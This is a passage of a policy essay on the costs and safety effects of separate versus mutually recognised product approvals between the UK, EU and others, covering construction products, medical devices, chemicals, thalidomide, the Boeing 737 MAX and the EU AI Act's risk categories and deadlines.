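Morrell and Day's review is more independent. The government commissioned it after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in June 2017, to find out how to strengthen the testing of construction products. Most of its evidence dates from 2021, during the argument about the UKCA mark.

Morrell and Day found that the whole system, from writing standards to overseeing the assessors, was overloaded and slow, and that this threatened the quality of the work. They also found that nobody had analysed the size of the British testing market, so when ministers set the industry a deadline, there was little understanding of how much work it could do, how far it could grow or how extra demand would affect prices.

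The review criticised the assessors themselves. At the public inquiry into the fire, witnesses had testified that some testers failed to follow proper procedures and that some certificates were not based on proper tests. Morrell and Day's terms of reference did not let them decide whether this was true, so they considered how to prevent such failures if it was. They reported that few assessment bodies had shown any obvious sense that they needed to change. They proposed a legal duty on assessors to act in the public interest, and another to warn the regulator when they suspect a manufacturer of manipulating the system. They also wanted UKAS to make its oversight less predictable and to tell the government about capacity shortages.

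Enforcement was the biggest gap. Morrell and Day could find no prosecutions under the construction products regulation since it came into force, and called enforcement "almost totally non-existent". Over 13 years the EU's alert system for dangerous products received 113 notices about construction products, three of them from the UK. Local Trading Standards officers told the reviewers that they lacked the money, staff and skills for this work. Day told MPs that officers could tell on sight whether a bottle of wine followed the rules, but would have no idea about a building.

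About two-thirds of construction products also fell outside the regulation altogether, because they had no agreed standard. Morrell told MPs that there was a standard for bidets but none for fire doors, at least when he and Day did their review. (Both the two-thirds figure and their estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 unregulated products are anecdotal, as they acknowledge.)

The UKCA plan addressed none of this. It would have used scarce laboratory time to retest the heat output of radiators, while fire doors still had no required test. Morrell and Day thought the argument over marking had distracted the industry from improving the system in the longer term. Morrell cited a government estimate that defective products cause less than 5% of building failures, and said that far more come from using products wrongly, which a laboratory cannot detect before sale. In 2026 the government was still consulting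 on reform through the housing ministry's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (MHCLG, 2026).

### Medicines

Medicines regulation had a similar shortage of capacity, without the moving deadlines. For nearly fifty years the UK was part of the EU's approval system, in which national regulators divide the assessment of new medicines and all use the results. After Brexit the UK regulator, the MHRA, had to make its own decisions for Great Britain. Barnard and colleagues report that the sudden growth in its responsibilities caused "a marked slowdown in approvals".

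They give no figures, so we can't tell how long the delays were or how much of the slowdown had other causes. The comparison with radiators is still useful because the MHRA already had its legal powers and experienced reviewers, and could plan without waiting for manufacturers' orders. It fell behind anyway, which suggests that losing access to shared work can overload even a regulator without the laboratories' commercial problems.

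Britain responded by introducing a route for approving medicines that trusted foreign regulators have already approved. The MHRA still makes the decision, but it can rely on the foreign regulator's assessment.

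## What does it cost when neighbours stop accepting each other's approvals?

Test fees are the easiest cost to count, but exporters probably lose more from sales they delay or give up. Firms also pay for separate labels and for representatives abroad, and some pay to prepare for rules that governments then drop.

### Paying for the same check twice

The best figures on fees come from the British government, which in 2024 had to justify accepting the CE mark indefinitely. It compared this with what manufacturers would have paid if the UKCA mark had become compulsory in January 2025. In its *Impact Assessment for the Product Safety and Metrology etc. (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the Department for Business and Trade estimated that British businesses would save £640.5 million over ten years, with a range from £185 million to £1.66 billion. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an official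 watchdog, rated the analysis "fit for purpose" in *The Product Safety and Metrology etc. (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024).

About 90% of the saving is fees for duplicate assessments, which officials worked out as follows:

- About 18,500 British manufacturers make goods covered by the law. Of these, 52% did not yet use the UKCA mark, and about 20% of manufacturers export to the EU. That leaves roughly 2,000 firms that would have needed two approvals.
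- Each firm puts about six product ranges a year through an outside assessment.
- For 40% of these, a British body would insist on a full assessment, at an average of £13,300. For the other 60% it would rely on the EU body's work and charge about £2,000.

This comes to £39,200 per firm per year, or about £77 million in total. The 40% may be too high. In a survey with about 110 responses, only 17% of the firms that answered this question had needed new tests for all or most of their products. If the true share were 20%, the cost per firm would fall by about a third. However, the estimate leaves out foreign manufacturers, even though Britain imports about £110 billion of goods a year that need one of the two marks.

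Officials also assumed that neither side would change its rules, so the figure covers only the cost of checking the same thing twice. The saving may shrink. The 2024 law covers 21 sets of regulations, including the rules on hazardous substances missing from the 2023 list, but it accepts EU requirements only as they stood at the end of 2024. The EU's new machinery regulation applies from 2027, and the department warned that machines made to it might break British rules. A later impact assessment for the bill that gave ministers power to copy EU changes listed cost and confusion for businesses among the results of doing nothing.

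British assessors lose the fees that manufacturers save. The department thought some of the 145 approved bodies might leave the market, but couldn't estimate how many. It noted that their staff also help write standards and advise on regulations, and that this expertise would be hard to regain.

### Why a second approval drives out small sellers

An assessor charges roughly the same whether a firm sells 500 units or 50,000. Suppose two firms each make a gas heater that sells for £200 and earns a profit of £20. The table shows what a second approval costs each firm per heater if it must recover the fee from one year's sales in the second market. The sales figures are invented, and the fees are the department's averages, along with the highest average that any firm in its survey reported.

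| Fee | Per heater, 50,000 sold | Per heater, 500 sold | Sales needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000, assessor reuses earlier tests | 4p | £4 | 100 |
| £13,300, full assessment | 27p | £26.60 | 665 |
| £200,000, highest in the survey | £4 | £400 | 10,000 |

A full assessment would barely affect the large firm. The small firm would lose £6.60 on every heater and would do better to leave the market. It would stay if the assessor reused the earlier tests, even though it would still pay for two certificates. Mutual acceptance of test reports can therefore matter more to a small exporter than mutual acceptance of certificates.

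The cost per heater also depends on how long the approval lasts. If it lasted five years, the small firm could spread the full fee over 2,500 heaters, at £5.32 each, and still make a profit. It couldn't do this if the rules or the product changed every year.

The Department for Business and Trade agreed that small firms could gain most relative to their costs, but large firms pay most of the total cost because they are much more likely to export. Only 5% of British businesses with fewer than 50 employees export goods, compared with 25% of those with at least 250. These figures don't show how many small firms would export if it were cheaper, though trade data give some indication that the number matters. *Supply chain lock-in and the selective destruction of EU-UK trade* (Du, Shepotylo and Shi, 2026) reports that few new trading relationships between Britain and the EU have formed in five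 years, and attributes this partly to the rules on where a product's components come from.

### Labels, representatives and abandoned plans

Changing a label costs most firms little. Officials assumed that 60% of the 9,600 manufacturers not yet using the UKCA mark would pay about £1,150 to add it permanently, and that 10% would pay ten times as much. The total came to £31 million. However, an electronics industry representative told the government that altering a tool to stamp a new mark could cost over £20,000 per product range.

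A second regime can also require companies to have a legal presence abroad or file a complete second set of paperwork. Chemical makers have some of the heaviest paperwork because they must register the same substances separately in Britain and the EU.

The £640.5 million counts only future savings, so it excludes the money that firms spent on the UKCA mark before ministers changed their minds. About 48% of affected manufacturers, or 8,900 firms, were already using the mark by spring 2023. If each had paid the department's average of £3,560 for new marking, they would have spent roughly £32 million. Many probably paid less, because the rules allowed them to put the mark on a sticky label or an accompanying document. But the estimate excludes assessments, staff time and the money that laboratories spent on expansion.

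Nobody has estimated the cost of withdrawn products either. Some overseas suppliers told officials they would limit sales to Britain if it stopped recognising the CE mark, and British manufacturers said some of their foreign suppliers were reluctant to adopt UKCA. These were statements of intention from companies with an interest in the outcome, and they were never tested because the government did not carry out its plan to end recognition.

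### Exports that Britain may have lost

The British figures above are for a cost that ministers avoided, but British exporters have been paying the corresponding cost of selling to the EU since it stopped recognising British assessors in 2021.

In *Aligning for growth*, published in September 2026 by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, Joseph Sassoon and Holger Breinlich estimate that an EU-UK mutual recognition agreement would raise UK exports by between £3.7 billion and £6.5 billion a year, equivalent to about 0.1% or 0.18% of GDP.

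The study starts from a gravity model, a standard equation in which trade between two countries depends on factors such as their size and the distance between them. It compares British exports to the EU with the rest of the world's exports to the EU, including trade between EU members. To isolate the effect of lost recognition, it tests whether British exports fell further behind after Brexit in goods that a recognition agreement would cover than in other goods. It leaves out 2020 because of the pandemic, removes re-exports where possible, and uses a large language model to help sort goods by their testing requirements.

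IPPR's *UK exports to EU could have been £6.5 billion a year higher*, the press release, gives estimates for the three industries with the largest losses:

- Motor vehicles and parts: £2.48 billion to £3.42 billion a year.
- Electronics: £1.17 billion to £1.67 billion.
- Pharmaceuticals: £0.74 billion to £0.82 billion.

The lower estimates for these industries add up to £4.4 billion, more than the lower estimate for all goods together. Either some other goods did better than the model predicts, or the estimates come from different versions of the model. In both cases, the industry figures are less certain than their narrow ranges suggest.

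The researchers checked whether the pandemic, supply chain changes, sanctions on Russia, energy prices or re-exports could explain the result, and the effect remained large. The method is less able to rule out events that affected only one British industry. If a British car factory closed for unrelated reasons after 2020, the lost exports would look like an effect of testing rules. This matters because cars make up about half of the total, and British and EU authorities already accept the same United Nations approvals for many car parts.

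The figures are also estimates of what Britain would have exported from 2021 to 2024 if it had kept recognition. A treaty signed now might bring back less, since some customers have found other suppliers. IPPR compares the 0.18% with annual growth of 1.5%, but the gain would be a one-off rise in the level of GDP.

Even so, the lost sales are much larger than the fees. The government's estimate of the fees works out at about £64 million a year, and IPPR's estimate of the lost sales is 60 to 100 times that. IPPR's figure measures sales rather than profit, and the government's counts only what British manufacturers would have paid to keep selling at home. But at a 10% margin, exporters would still have lost £370 million to £650 million a year in profit.

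Losing recognition caused only part of the damage Brexit did to trade. IPPR's *Brexit has cut UK exports to the EU by 14.5 per cent*, from June 2026, puts the total cost of lower goods exports at 0.63% of GDP. If the two IPPR studies are comparable, the lack of a recognition agreement accounts for between a sixth and a little under a third of that cost. The Centre for European Reform's *Rejoining customs union would not fix damage caused by Brexit, research finds* attributes 10 percentage points of a 12% fall in exports to leaving the single market, and reports that regulatory costs such as certification did much more harm than customs barriers. The 10-point figure covers far more than testing, so a treaty on test reports would leave much of the regulatory cost in place.

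### Switzerland's medical devices

Switzerland shows what happens when recognition ends even though the rules still match. Du and colleagues note that its agreement with the EU on conformity assessment has covered twenty product categories since 2002, and medical devices were one of them. On 26 May 2021, a stricter EU regulation on devices and a revised Swiss law both took effect. According to the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's notice *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021* (2021), the two sides also had to update their agreement to keep barrier-free trade and joint surveillance.

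The European Commission refused a full update for a reason unrelated to devices. Since 2014 the EU had been negotiating a broader agreement on how Switzerland takes part in its market, and it would not update the recognition agreement until that was settled. The Commission called this "fundamentally a level playing field issue". In March 2021 it offered a limited change as a precaution, although it didn't expect large disruptions to health care. The recognition agreement's chapter on devices lapsed anyway. The Federal Office of Public Health's *Medical devices legislation* says the Commission has treated Switzerland as a third country for medical devices since May 2021, and for laboratory diagnostic tests since May 2022.

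Swiss manufacturers now needed an authorised representative in the EU, who takes on some of their legal liability, and new labels naming that representative. Swiss Medtech, the industry's trade association, estimated that this would cost 114 million Swiss francs at first and 75 million a year after that. These sums are about 2% and 1.4% of Switzerland's 5.2 billion francs of device exports to the EU.

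In an anonymous survey, manufacturers expected the approval of their products to take a year longer on average, and up to two years for some. Swiss Medtech's *Trade barrier for Swiss medical devices costs time and money* forecast that sales would fall by about 1 billion francs over three years as a result. This is roughly 330 million a year, or more than four times the yearly cost of the paperwork. Both figures are forecasts by an industry that was campaigning to get recognition back, so neither shows what the lapse cost.

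Exports seem to have held up. In September 2026, Pfaff (2026) reported in *Swiss medtech firms sounds alarm about domestic industry* that the Swiss medtech industry was successful abroad but struggling at home. Exports might have been higher still with mutual recognition, but the report is hard to reconcile with a lasting collapse in sales to the EU.

Switzerland also had to protect its own supply, since 54% of its imported devices came from the EU, according to the law firm MME (2021). Refusing EU certificates in return would have hurt Swiss hospitals, so Switzerland kept accepting them but required foreign manufacturers to appoint a Swiss representative. The government approved transition periods a week before the lapse to give companies time to adapt. In November 2022, the Swiss parliament told the government to also accept devices approved by regulators outside Europe, such as the US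 Food and Drug Administration.

The Swiss government ended up in much the same position as the British one, accepting EU approvals without the EU accepting Swiss ones. Copying EU law was not enough to keep the EU's recognition, because the EU also wanted a wider political agreement.

### What AI rules cost

The best-known cost estimates for AI date from 2021, when the EU AI Act was still a proposal, and start from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The European Commission ordered the study from the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. Its headline result was that compliance would cost 17% of total investment in AI, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*.

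The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the Commission's material to calculate that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025, and €31 billion over five years. The figure made headlines around the world. CEPS (2021) responded that September because the calculation relied on CEPS's own study.

The dispute is partly about whether to count the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling how a company develops its products. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) quotes Ben Mueller, who wrote the €31 billion study, as saying he included it. Setting up such a system costs hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff called counting this cost "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have one.

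The other assumption is how many AI systems count as high-risk. The Center said that the Act would cover more than a third of the non-financial economy by value. If a third of every €100 million spent on AI went into high-risk systems, compliance at 17% would cost about €5.7 million, compared with €1.7 million if the share were a tenth. Mueller himself said that the debate depended on this fraction.

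The cost for a single small firm was also disputed. The Center said that a business with up to 50 employees could pay as much as €400,000 for one high-risk product. An EU official told Tech Monitor that this was false and that the Center had confused the Commission's assessment with the study behind it. The Commission reasonably argues that a firm that already has a quality management system shouldn't count its full price again. But a start-up without one must pay for it and has few products over which to spread the cost.

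All of these figures are for compliance with one set of rules. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance*, written for the British government, estimates compliance costs but discusses trade costs without quantifying them. Its annexes note that the EU study counted only compliance costs, and so missed effects such as higher prices and uncertainty.

### The share that comes from having two regimes

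On the British figures for ordinary products, if a first approval costs £13,300 and the second assessor reuses the tests, the second approval adds £2,000, or 13% of the combined bill. If the second assessor repeats everything, the second approval makes up 50% of the bill. On the government's assumption that 40% of products need a full assessment, it makes up about a third. These shares cover only assessors' fees, and would be lower if they included the cost of designing a safe product, which manufacturers would have to pay under any regime.

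For AI, the share is probably much smaller at present. Britain has no approval scheme for AI, so a British company that sells recruitment software in the EU needs only the EU's assessment. Almost all of the disputed €31 billion would therefore be the cost of having rules at all.

This could change if Britain introduced its own approvals. If the two laws had similar requirements, a company could use one quality management system in both markets, and the main repeated cost would be the assessor's fee. If the laws required different records or tests, the company would also have to repeat some of the more expensive work. Frequent updates would add to the cost, because a developer that needed new approvals every few months would have little time to recover the fees, like the heater maker with only one year of sales.

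## Are people safer when neighbouring regulators decide separately?

People are sometimes safer when neighbouring regulators decide separately, if the second regulator examines the evidence itself and each acts on what the other finds. There is no such benefit if the second regulator copies its neighbour, and people can be less safe if it has to redo work that was shared, with fewer staff. Few researchers have measured harm to people directly, so most of the evidence comes from studies of recalls, a count of restricted chemicals and a few well-documented disasters.

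### Medical devices that reached Europe first

The best statistics compare the EU with the United States, which are not neighbours but have long approved the same medical devices under different rules. In the 2000s a manufacturer could sell a new device in the EU once a notified body agreed that it worked as intended and was probably safe. Some notified bodies were lenient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted clinical trials showing that a high-risk device was reasonably safe and effective, so many devices reached European patients first.

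Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new devices for the heart, joints and nervous system that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010. They searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016, and found at least one for 62 (27%) of the 232 devices that the EU approved first and 11 (14%) of the 77 that the US approved first.

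The two groups contained different kinds of device, so the researchers adjusted for medical field, approval route, company size and the passage of time. After adjustment, a device approved first in the EU was 2.9 times as likely to have its first alert or recall at any given point. The smaller group had only 11 problems, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.2. For recalls alone the ratio was 4.6, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

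Factors other than weak European approval could explain part of the gap. The "EU first" group includes 103 devices that the US had not approved. The FDA may have refused some of them, and the manufacturers of others may never have applied. Hwang and colleagues gave these devices their own term in the model, which helps, but the model cannot show why a company stayed out of the American market.

Timing is another explanation. Hwang and colleagues suggest that products introduced earlier in their development are more likely to cause harm. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that, for devices approved in both places, the typical gap between approvals was one month on the FDA's lighter route and three years on its strictest one. Three years is long enough for faults to appear in Europe and the manufacturer to correct them before American patients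 receive the device. If this is what happened, Americans were safer partly because Europeans used the devices first, a benefit the two markets cannot both have.

Alerts and recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm because they depend on someone noticing and reporting a fault. They also leave out the patients whom an early device helped. Hwang told TCTMD that the EU did a good job of approving the most valuable devices quickly, but that the same speed let in devices that were riskier or did not work.

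In some cases the American refusal clearly protected people. In evidence to a committee of British MPs, the BMJ (2012) listed devices that the EU approved and the FDA rejected. They included the French PIP breast implant, which failed in many women in Britain and the rest of Europe, and the ASR metal hip, which damaged joints and led to further surgery. The list does not show how often the FDA was right, because some of the devices it rejected may have been good.

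### Did other researchers find the same?

An earlier comparison, *EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment* (Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall, 2011), estimated that the EU and the US each had about 21 severe recalls a year from 2005 to 2009. The EU had no central record of recalls, so the three consultants collected notices from national regulators. They found 63 that matched the FDA's most serious class and multiplied that number by 1.66 to allow for notices they had not examined.

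They could not calculate a rate, because nobody published the number of devices on sale in the EU. Even with equal counts, the European rate could be lower if Europe had more devices, or higher if its regulators recorded fewer of the problems. The systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* notes that AdvaMed, the American device makers' trade association, paid for the comparison, which was not peer reviewed. It also reports that better data were hard to get. When researchers asked the manufacturers of 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain for details, only four supplied them.

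The consultants matched 23 of the most serious recalls between the US and the EU, and found that the US had published 12 of them first and the EU 11. Publication dates are only a rough guide to who found a fault first, but neither side was consistently ahead, so each probably had something to learn from the other.

The closest later study to Hwang's is Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues (2024), in *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*. It covers 230 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023. Manufacturers later recalled 31.5% of the 184 devices that they had launched abroad first, and 19.6% of the 46 that they had launched in the US first. (The paper's discussion cites Hwang's study as showing greater risk for US-first devices, which is the reverse of its finding.)

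The difference is in the same direction as Hwang's but is much weaker evidence. Kadakia and colleagues did not test whether it was statistically significant, and on a standard test a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in nine. They also did not adjust for the type of device, and 31% of the devices launched abroad first sustained or supported life, compared with 17% of the others. US-first launches became more common towards the end of the period, so those devices had, on average, less time to be recalled.

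The same data give some reason to doubt that waiting makes a second market safer. Where Kadakia and colleagues could find the dates, devices launched abroad first had typically been on sale there for five years before the FDA approved them, and almost a third were still recalled afterwards. Eight had already come off a foreign market when the FDA approved them, though the figures don't show whether safety was the reason.

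Two regulators may also miss the same problems. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research on 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. About 35% had a serious recall, typically 2.6 years after approval, but the main trials had followed patients for only six to nine months. Most of the recalls came from causes that existed before approval, such as a flawed design, yet few features of the devices or their trials predicted which devices would be recalled. A second regulator that read the same short trials would probably have approved many of the same devices.

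### European patients and American trials

A strict regulator in one market can help people in another, even if the second market's rules don't change. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, the small tubes that hold a blocked artery open, from 2004 to 2013. European doctors had an average of 39 models to choose from, and American doctors had 11. Among stents with a published trial, the trials of FDA-approved models averaged 1,313 patients, compared with 280 for models sold only in the EU.

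Once a stent went into American trials, European hospitals gradually used more of it, and their use became steadier. Neither happened with stents that had no American trial. The two economists concluded that European doctors were learning from the American results. In their model, Europeans would have been 6.4% worse off in the stent market if the US had required as little testing as the EU.

This is good evidence that different rules can benefit both sides, but someone has to bear the burden of testing. American patients typically waited ten months longer for a stent that both markets approved. Europe would also have gained 3% to 7% by requiring longer trials itself instead of relying on American ones.

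Grennan and Town inferred these benefits from doctors' choices and did not measure patients' health. They also point out that both sides had the same safety standard for stents, so their results concern evidence on how well a product works and cannot show what happens when safety standards differ.

### Britain's separate chemicals regime

Britain's chemicals regime is an example of a country leaving a shared system and rebuilding it alone. The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), requires companies to supply safety data on a substance before selling it. On 1 January 2021, Great Britain began running its own copy, UK REACH, with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) as its regulator.

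HSE started without the EU's data. Companies had often shared the cost of testing a substance and owned the results jointly, so a firm selling in Britain had to buy the right to resubmit them or repeat the tests. Defra, the environment department, estimated the cost to industry at about £2 billion, much more than for the UKCA mark. Much of that money would have paid for information already in the EU's database.

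Ministers kept postponing the deadlines while they looked for a cheaper method. The third extension moved them from 2026–2030 to 2029–2031, according to evidence on the UK Parliament website. In October 2026, Defra was still consulting on technical details of the cheaper method (Jackson, 2026, *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm*). Britain may therefore still be collecting basic safety data ten years after it left the EU's system.

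The environmental campaign group Green Alliance argues in *What has happened to British chemicals regulation since Brexit?* (2025) that the cheaper method carries its own safety risk. It says the previous government's proposed version cut hazard data to a minimum, which would make it hard for HSE to spot a danger. It adds that Defra's model works only if Britain reaches the same conclusions about hazards as the EU. If so, Britain would be paying for a separate system under which it could rarely depart from the EU's conclusions.

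Between Brexit and early 2026, Great Britain adopted two new restrictions on chemicals and the EU adopted 13, according to Reland. The British ones cover lead ammunition and tattoo inks. The EU's include microplastics added to products and cancer-causing substances in artificial football pitches. Over roughly the same period, the EU added 42 substances to its list of chemicals of very high concern and Britain added none.

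Green Alliance blames delays in UK chemical restrictions on a lack of data and trouble recruiting experts. The restriction on lead ammunition took four and a half years and cost over £1 million in public money. But a shortage of experts does not explain the delay over tattoo inks. Defra's *UK REACH restriction report* shows that HSE published its case for a restriction in May 2022 and gave ministers its final opinion in June 2023. Ministers decided on 30 December 2025, two and a half years later. The EU's restriction on tattoo inks had applied since January 2022.

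### Was the slower pace a choice?

HSE says Britain is trying to reach similar results by a different route. In February 2026 its director of chemicals regulation told MPs that Britain had "a slightly different philosophical approach" to PFAS, a large family of very long-lasting chemicals found in clothes, packaging and cookware. He said the EU wanted to restrict everything at once and then work out exemptions, whereas Britain would start with priorities and build up gradually.

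This has some merit. A small regulator cannot study thousands of substances at once, and a broad ban can push manufacturers towards substitutes that nobody has tested properly. Britain's restriction on lead ammunition, announced in 2025, also suggests that Britain can sometimes go further than the EU, which at the time had banned lead shot only in and around wetlands.

The record on PFAS fits the argument less well. Reland found that Britain had formally identified no PFAS priority beyond firefighting foam, while the EU had already restricted PFAS in several kinds of product. In July 2026 HSE was still consulting on the foam (HSE, *UK REACH*, 2026). Setting priorities could explain why HSE left other chemicals until later, but it cannot explain why ministers took so long to decide on tattoo ink after HSE had finished its work.

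UK ministers now seem to prefer following the EU on chemicals. In December 2025 the government promised to reform UK REACH by the end of 2028 so that Britain could adopt protections faster and in closer alignment with the EU. In February 2026 Defra began reviewing the EU's high-concern chemicals for the British list, according to the Chemical Industry Journal's *UK REACH* (2026). Baker (2026) reported in *UK to prioritise alignment with EU on chemicals regulation* that officials later told a trade show Britain would depart from EU chemicals rules only in "very exceptional circumstances".

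This change is also slow. In 2023 the EU created new hazard classes for chemicals, including hormone disruptors. Britain has not adopted them, and a minister said in November 2026 that HSE was still analysing the costs before legislation in 2027 (UK Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026)).

None of this shows how many people in Britain have been harmed. Counting restrictions gives minor and major ones equal weight, and I know of no study that compares exposure or illness in Great Britain and the EU since 2021. Many manufacturers sell the same product in both markets, so British consumers may get much of the EU's protection anyway.

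That is less likely for products whose use depends on local approval. In April 2025 British farmers could still use 12 pesticide ingredients that the EU had banned, and campaigners classed seven of them as highly hazardous. Green Alliance attributes this at least partly to the regulator automatically extending old approvals because it lacked the capacity to review them.

### Thalidomide in Canada and the United States

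The most famous case for separate regulators is thalidomide, a drug that one of them refused to approve. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It damaged the limbs and organs of unborn children. About 10,000 babies worldwide were born with serious defects, and many died.

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. At the time, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor reviewing the application, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept returning it as incomplete. She then read in a British medical journal that long-term users were suffering nerve damage, and asked the company to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company could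 not, and it withdrew the application in March 1962, after the drug had come off the market in West Germany and Britain.

Canada, which received an application from the same company, let thalidomide go on prescription sale in April 1961. More than 100 Canadian children were born with injuries from the drug. The FDA counted 17 such children in the United States, which had about ten times as many people. Their mothers had taken samples from doctors or obtained the drug abroad.

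Comparing Canada with the United States gives better evidence than the usual comparison with Europe. West Germany and Britain had no authority that had to check a new medicine's safety before sale, so the FDA was not correcting another regulator's mistake. Canada and the United States both had such an authority, and the two reached different decisions.

Separate decisions did not protect Canadians from thalidomide. Canada did not have to wait for answers to the questions raised by the US reviewer Frances Kelsey, and it kept the drug on sale for about three months after West Germany withdrew it. A single North American regulator would have spared Canada if Kelsey had been in charge, but it would have exposed ten times as many people if she had not.

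### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is an example of regulators who stopped checking for themselves and then started again. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017 and left much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Other countries had agreements with the US that let them rely on most of the FAA's work instead of repeating it. The EU's aviation agency, EASA, accepted the aircraft the same month. A panel of the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities later found that Boeing had not assessed MCAS as a complete system in the documents it gave the FAA. Regulators that relied on the FAA had little chance of noticing what it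 had missed.

After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, foreign regulators stopped waiting for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Britain and the EU followed a day later, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019.

EASA then did its own review of the design, including parts of the flight controls beyond MCAS. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, with some conditions of its own. It let pilots turn off a false stall warning, which shakes the control column and had distracted the crews, and barred airlines from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed to develop another source of the data that had wrongly triggered MCAS. Canada did its own review and also let pilots turn off the false warning.

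These foreign reviews made the aircraft's return more cautious, but we cannot tell whether the extra conditions prevented an accident. The main repair to MCAS came from Boeing and the FAA. The foreign reviews came after the deaths, and might have helped more if they had happened in 2017.

More reviews of the 737 MAX's design would not have caught every fault. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Nobody died. The EU and Canada had approved the design, but they relied on the FAA to oversee the factory.

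### What an independent check is worth

To illustrate these cases, suppose that companies try to sell 100 dangerous products in two neighbouring markets, and that a properly staffed regulator misses one in five. The table shows how many products get through under three arrangements. "Shared warnings" means that each market blocks anything the other's regulator catches.

| Arrangement | Missed by both regulators | Sold in each market without shared warnings | Sold in each market with shared warnings |
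|---|---|---|---|
| The second regulator copies the first | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two independent, fully staffed regulators | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Two independent regulators that split one pool of experts | 16 | 40 | 16 |

If two independent regulators each miss one danger in five, both miss the same one in only one case in 25. If the second copies the first, as roughly happened with the 737 MAX in 2017, both miss one danger in five. If the regulators are still independent but splitting the experts between them raises each one's miss rate to two in five, both miss four dangers in 25. That is slightly fewer than one in five, but each regulator misses twice as many dangers in its own market.

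The number of hazards that both regulators miss is therefore a misleading measure of safety unless warnings cross the border and the other side acts on them. With thalidomide, the FDA's doubts did not protect Canadians. In the split-pool case, each market would have to act on five out of every six of its neighbour's warnings just to be as safe as it was with one shared regulator.

Real regulators are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because they often read the same trials. Suppose that 10 of the 100 products have faults that no reviewer could find in the available evidence, and that each regulator still misses 20 products, including those 10. About 11 faulty products would then get past both regulators, compared with four in the table. Adding another reviewer would not help with the 10 that no reviewer could find, but longer trials or better monitoring after sale could.

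Acting on every refusal also keeps good products off the market. If each regulator independently rejects one good product in 10 by mistake, and each market blocks whatever the other rejects, 19 good products in 100 reach neither market. Some patients would be worse off without a good stent or new medicine.

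## How far apart are the AI rules of neighbouring jurisdictions?

As of December 2026, British and EU rules differ widely for the most powerful AI models but, for now, fairly little for most other uses. EU law already requires the makers of the most powerful models to test them and report serious incidents, while Britain only asks them to. Companies that sell software for screening job applicants still mainly face older discrimination and data protection laws in both places, because the EU has postponed its detailed rules for such software until December 2027.

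### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do:

- **Banned uses** include social scoring, building face databases by scraping the internet, and reading employees' emotions at work.
- **High-risk systems** fall into two groups. Stand-alone systems are high-risk if companies or public bodies use them in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing or border control. AI built into a product, such as a medical device or a lift, is generally high-risk if it affects safety and the product already needs outside assessment.
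- **Systems with transparency duties** include chatbots, which must disclose that they are machines, and tools that make deepfakes.
- **Everything else**, such as spam filters, gets no new duties.

A company can argue that its recruitment software is not high-risk because it only does a narrow clerical task, such as sorting CVs by date. This exception does not apply if the software builds profiles of individuals, as tools that rank candidates usually do.

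The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Their makers must document how they work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The maker of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

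Most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet these duties. Meta refused to sign, but it has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, although the Commission can demand access to evaluate it. Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

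### The EU postponed its own deadlines

The Act's duties start at different times, and in 2026 the EU moved the dates for high-risk systems:

| Duties | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Chatbots must disclose that they are machines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
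| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

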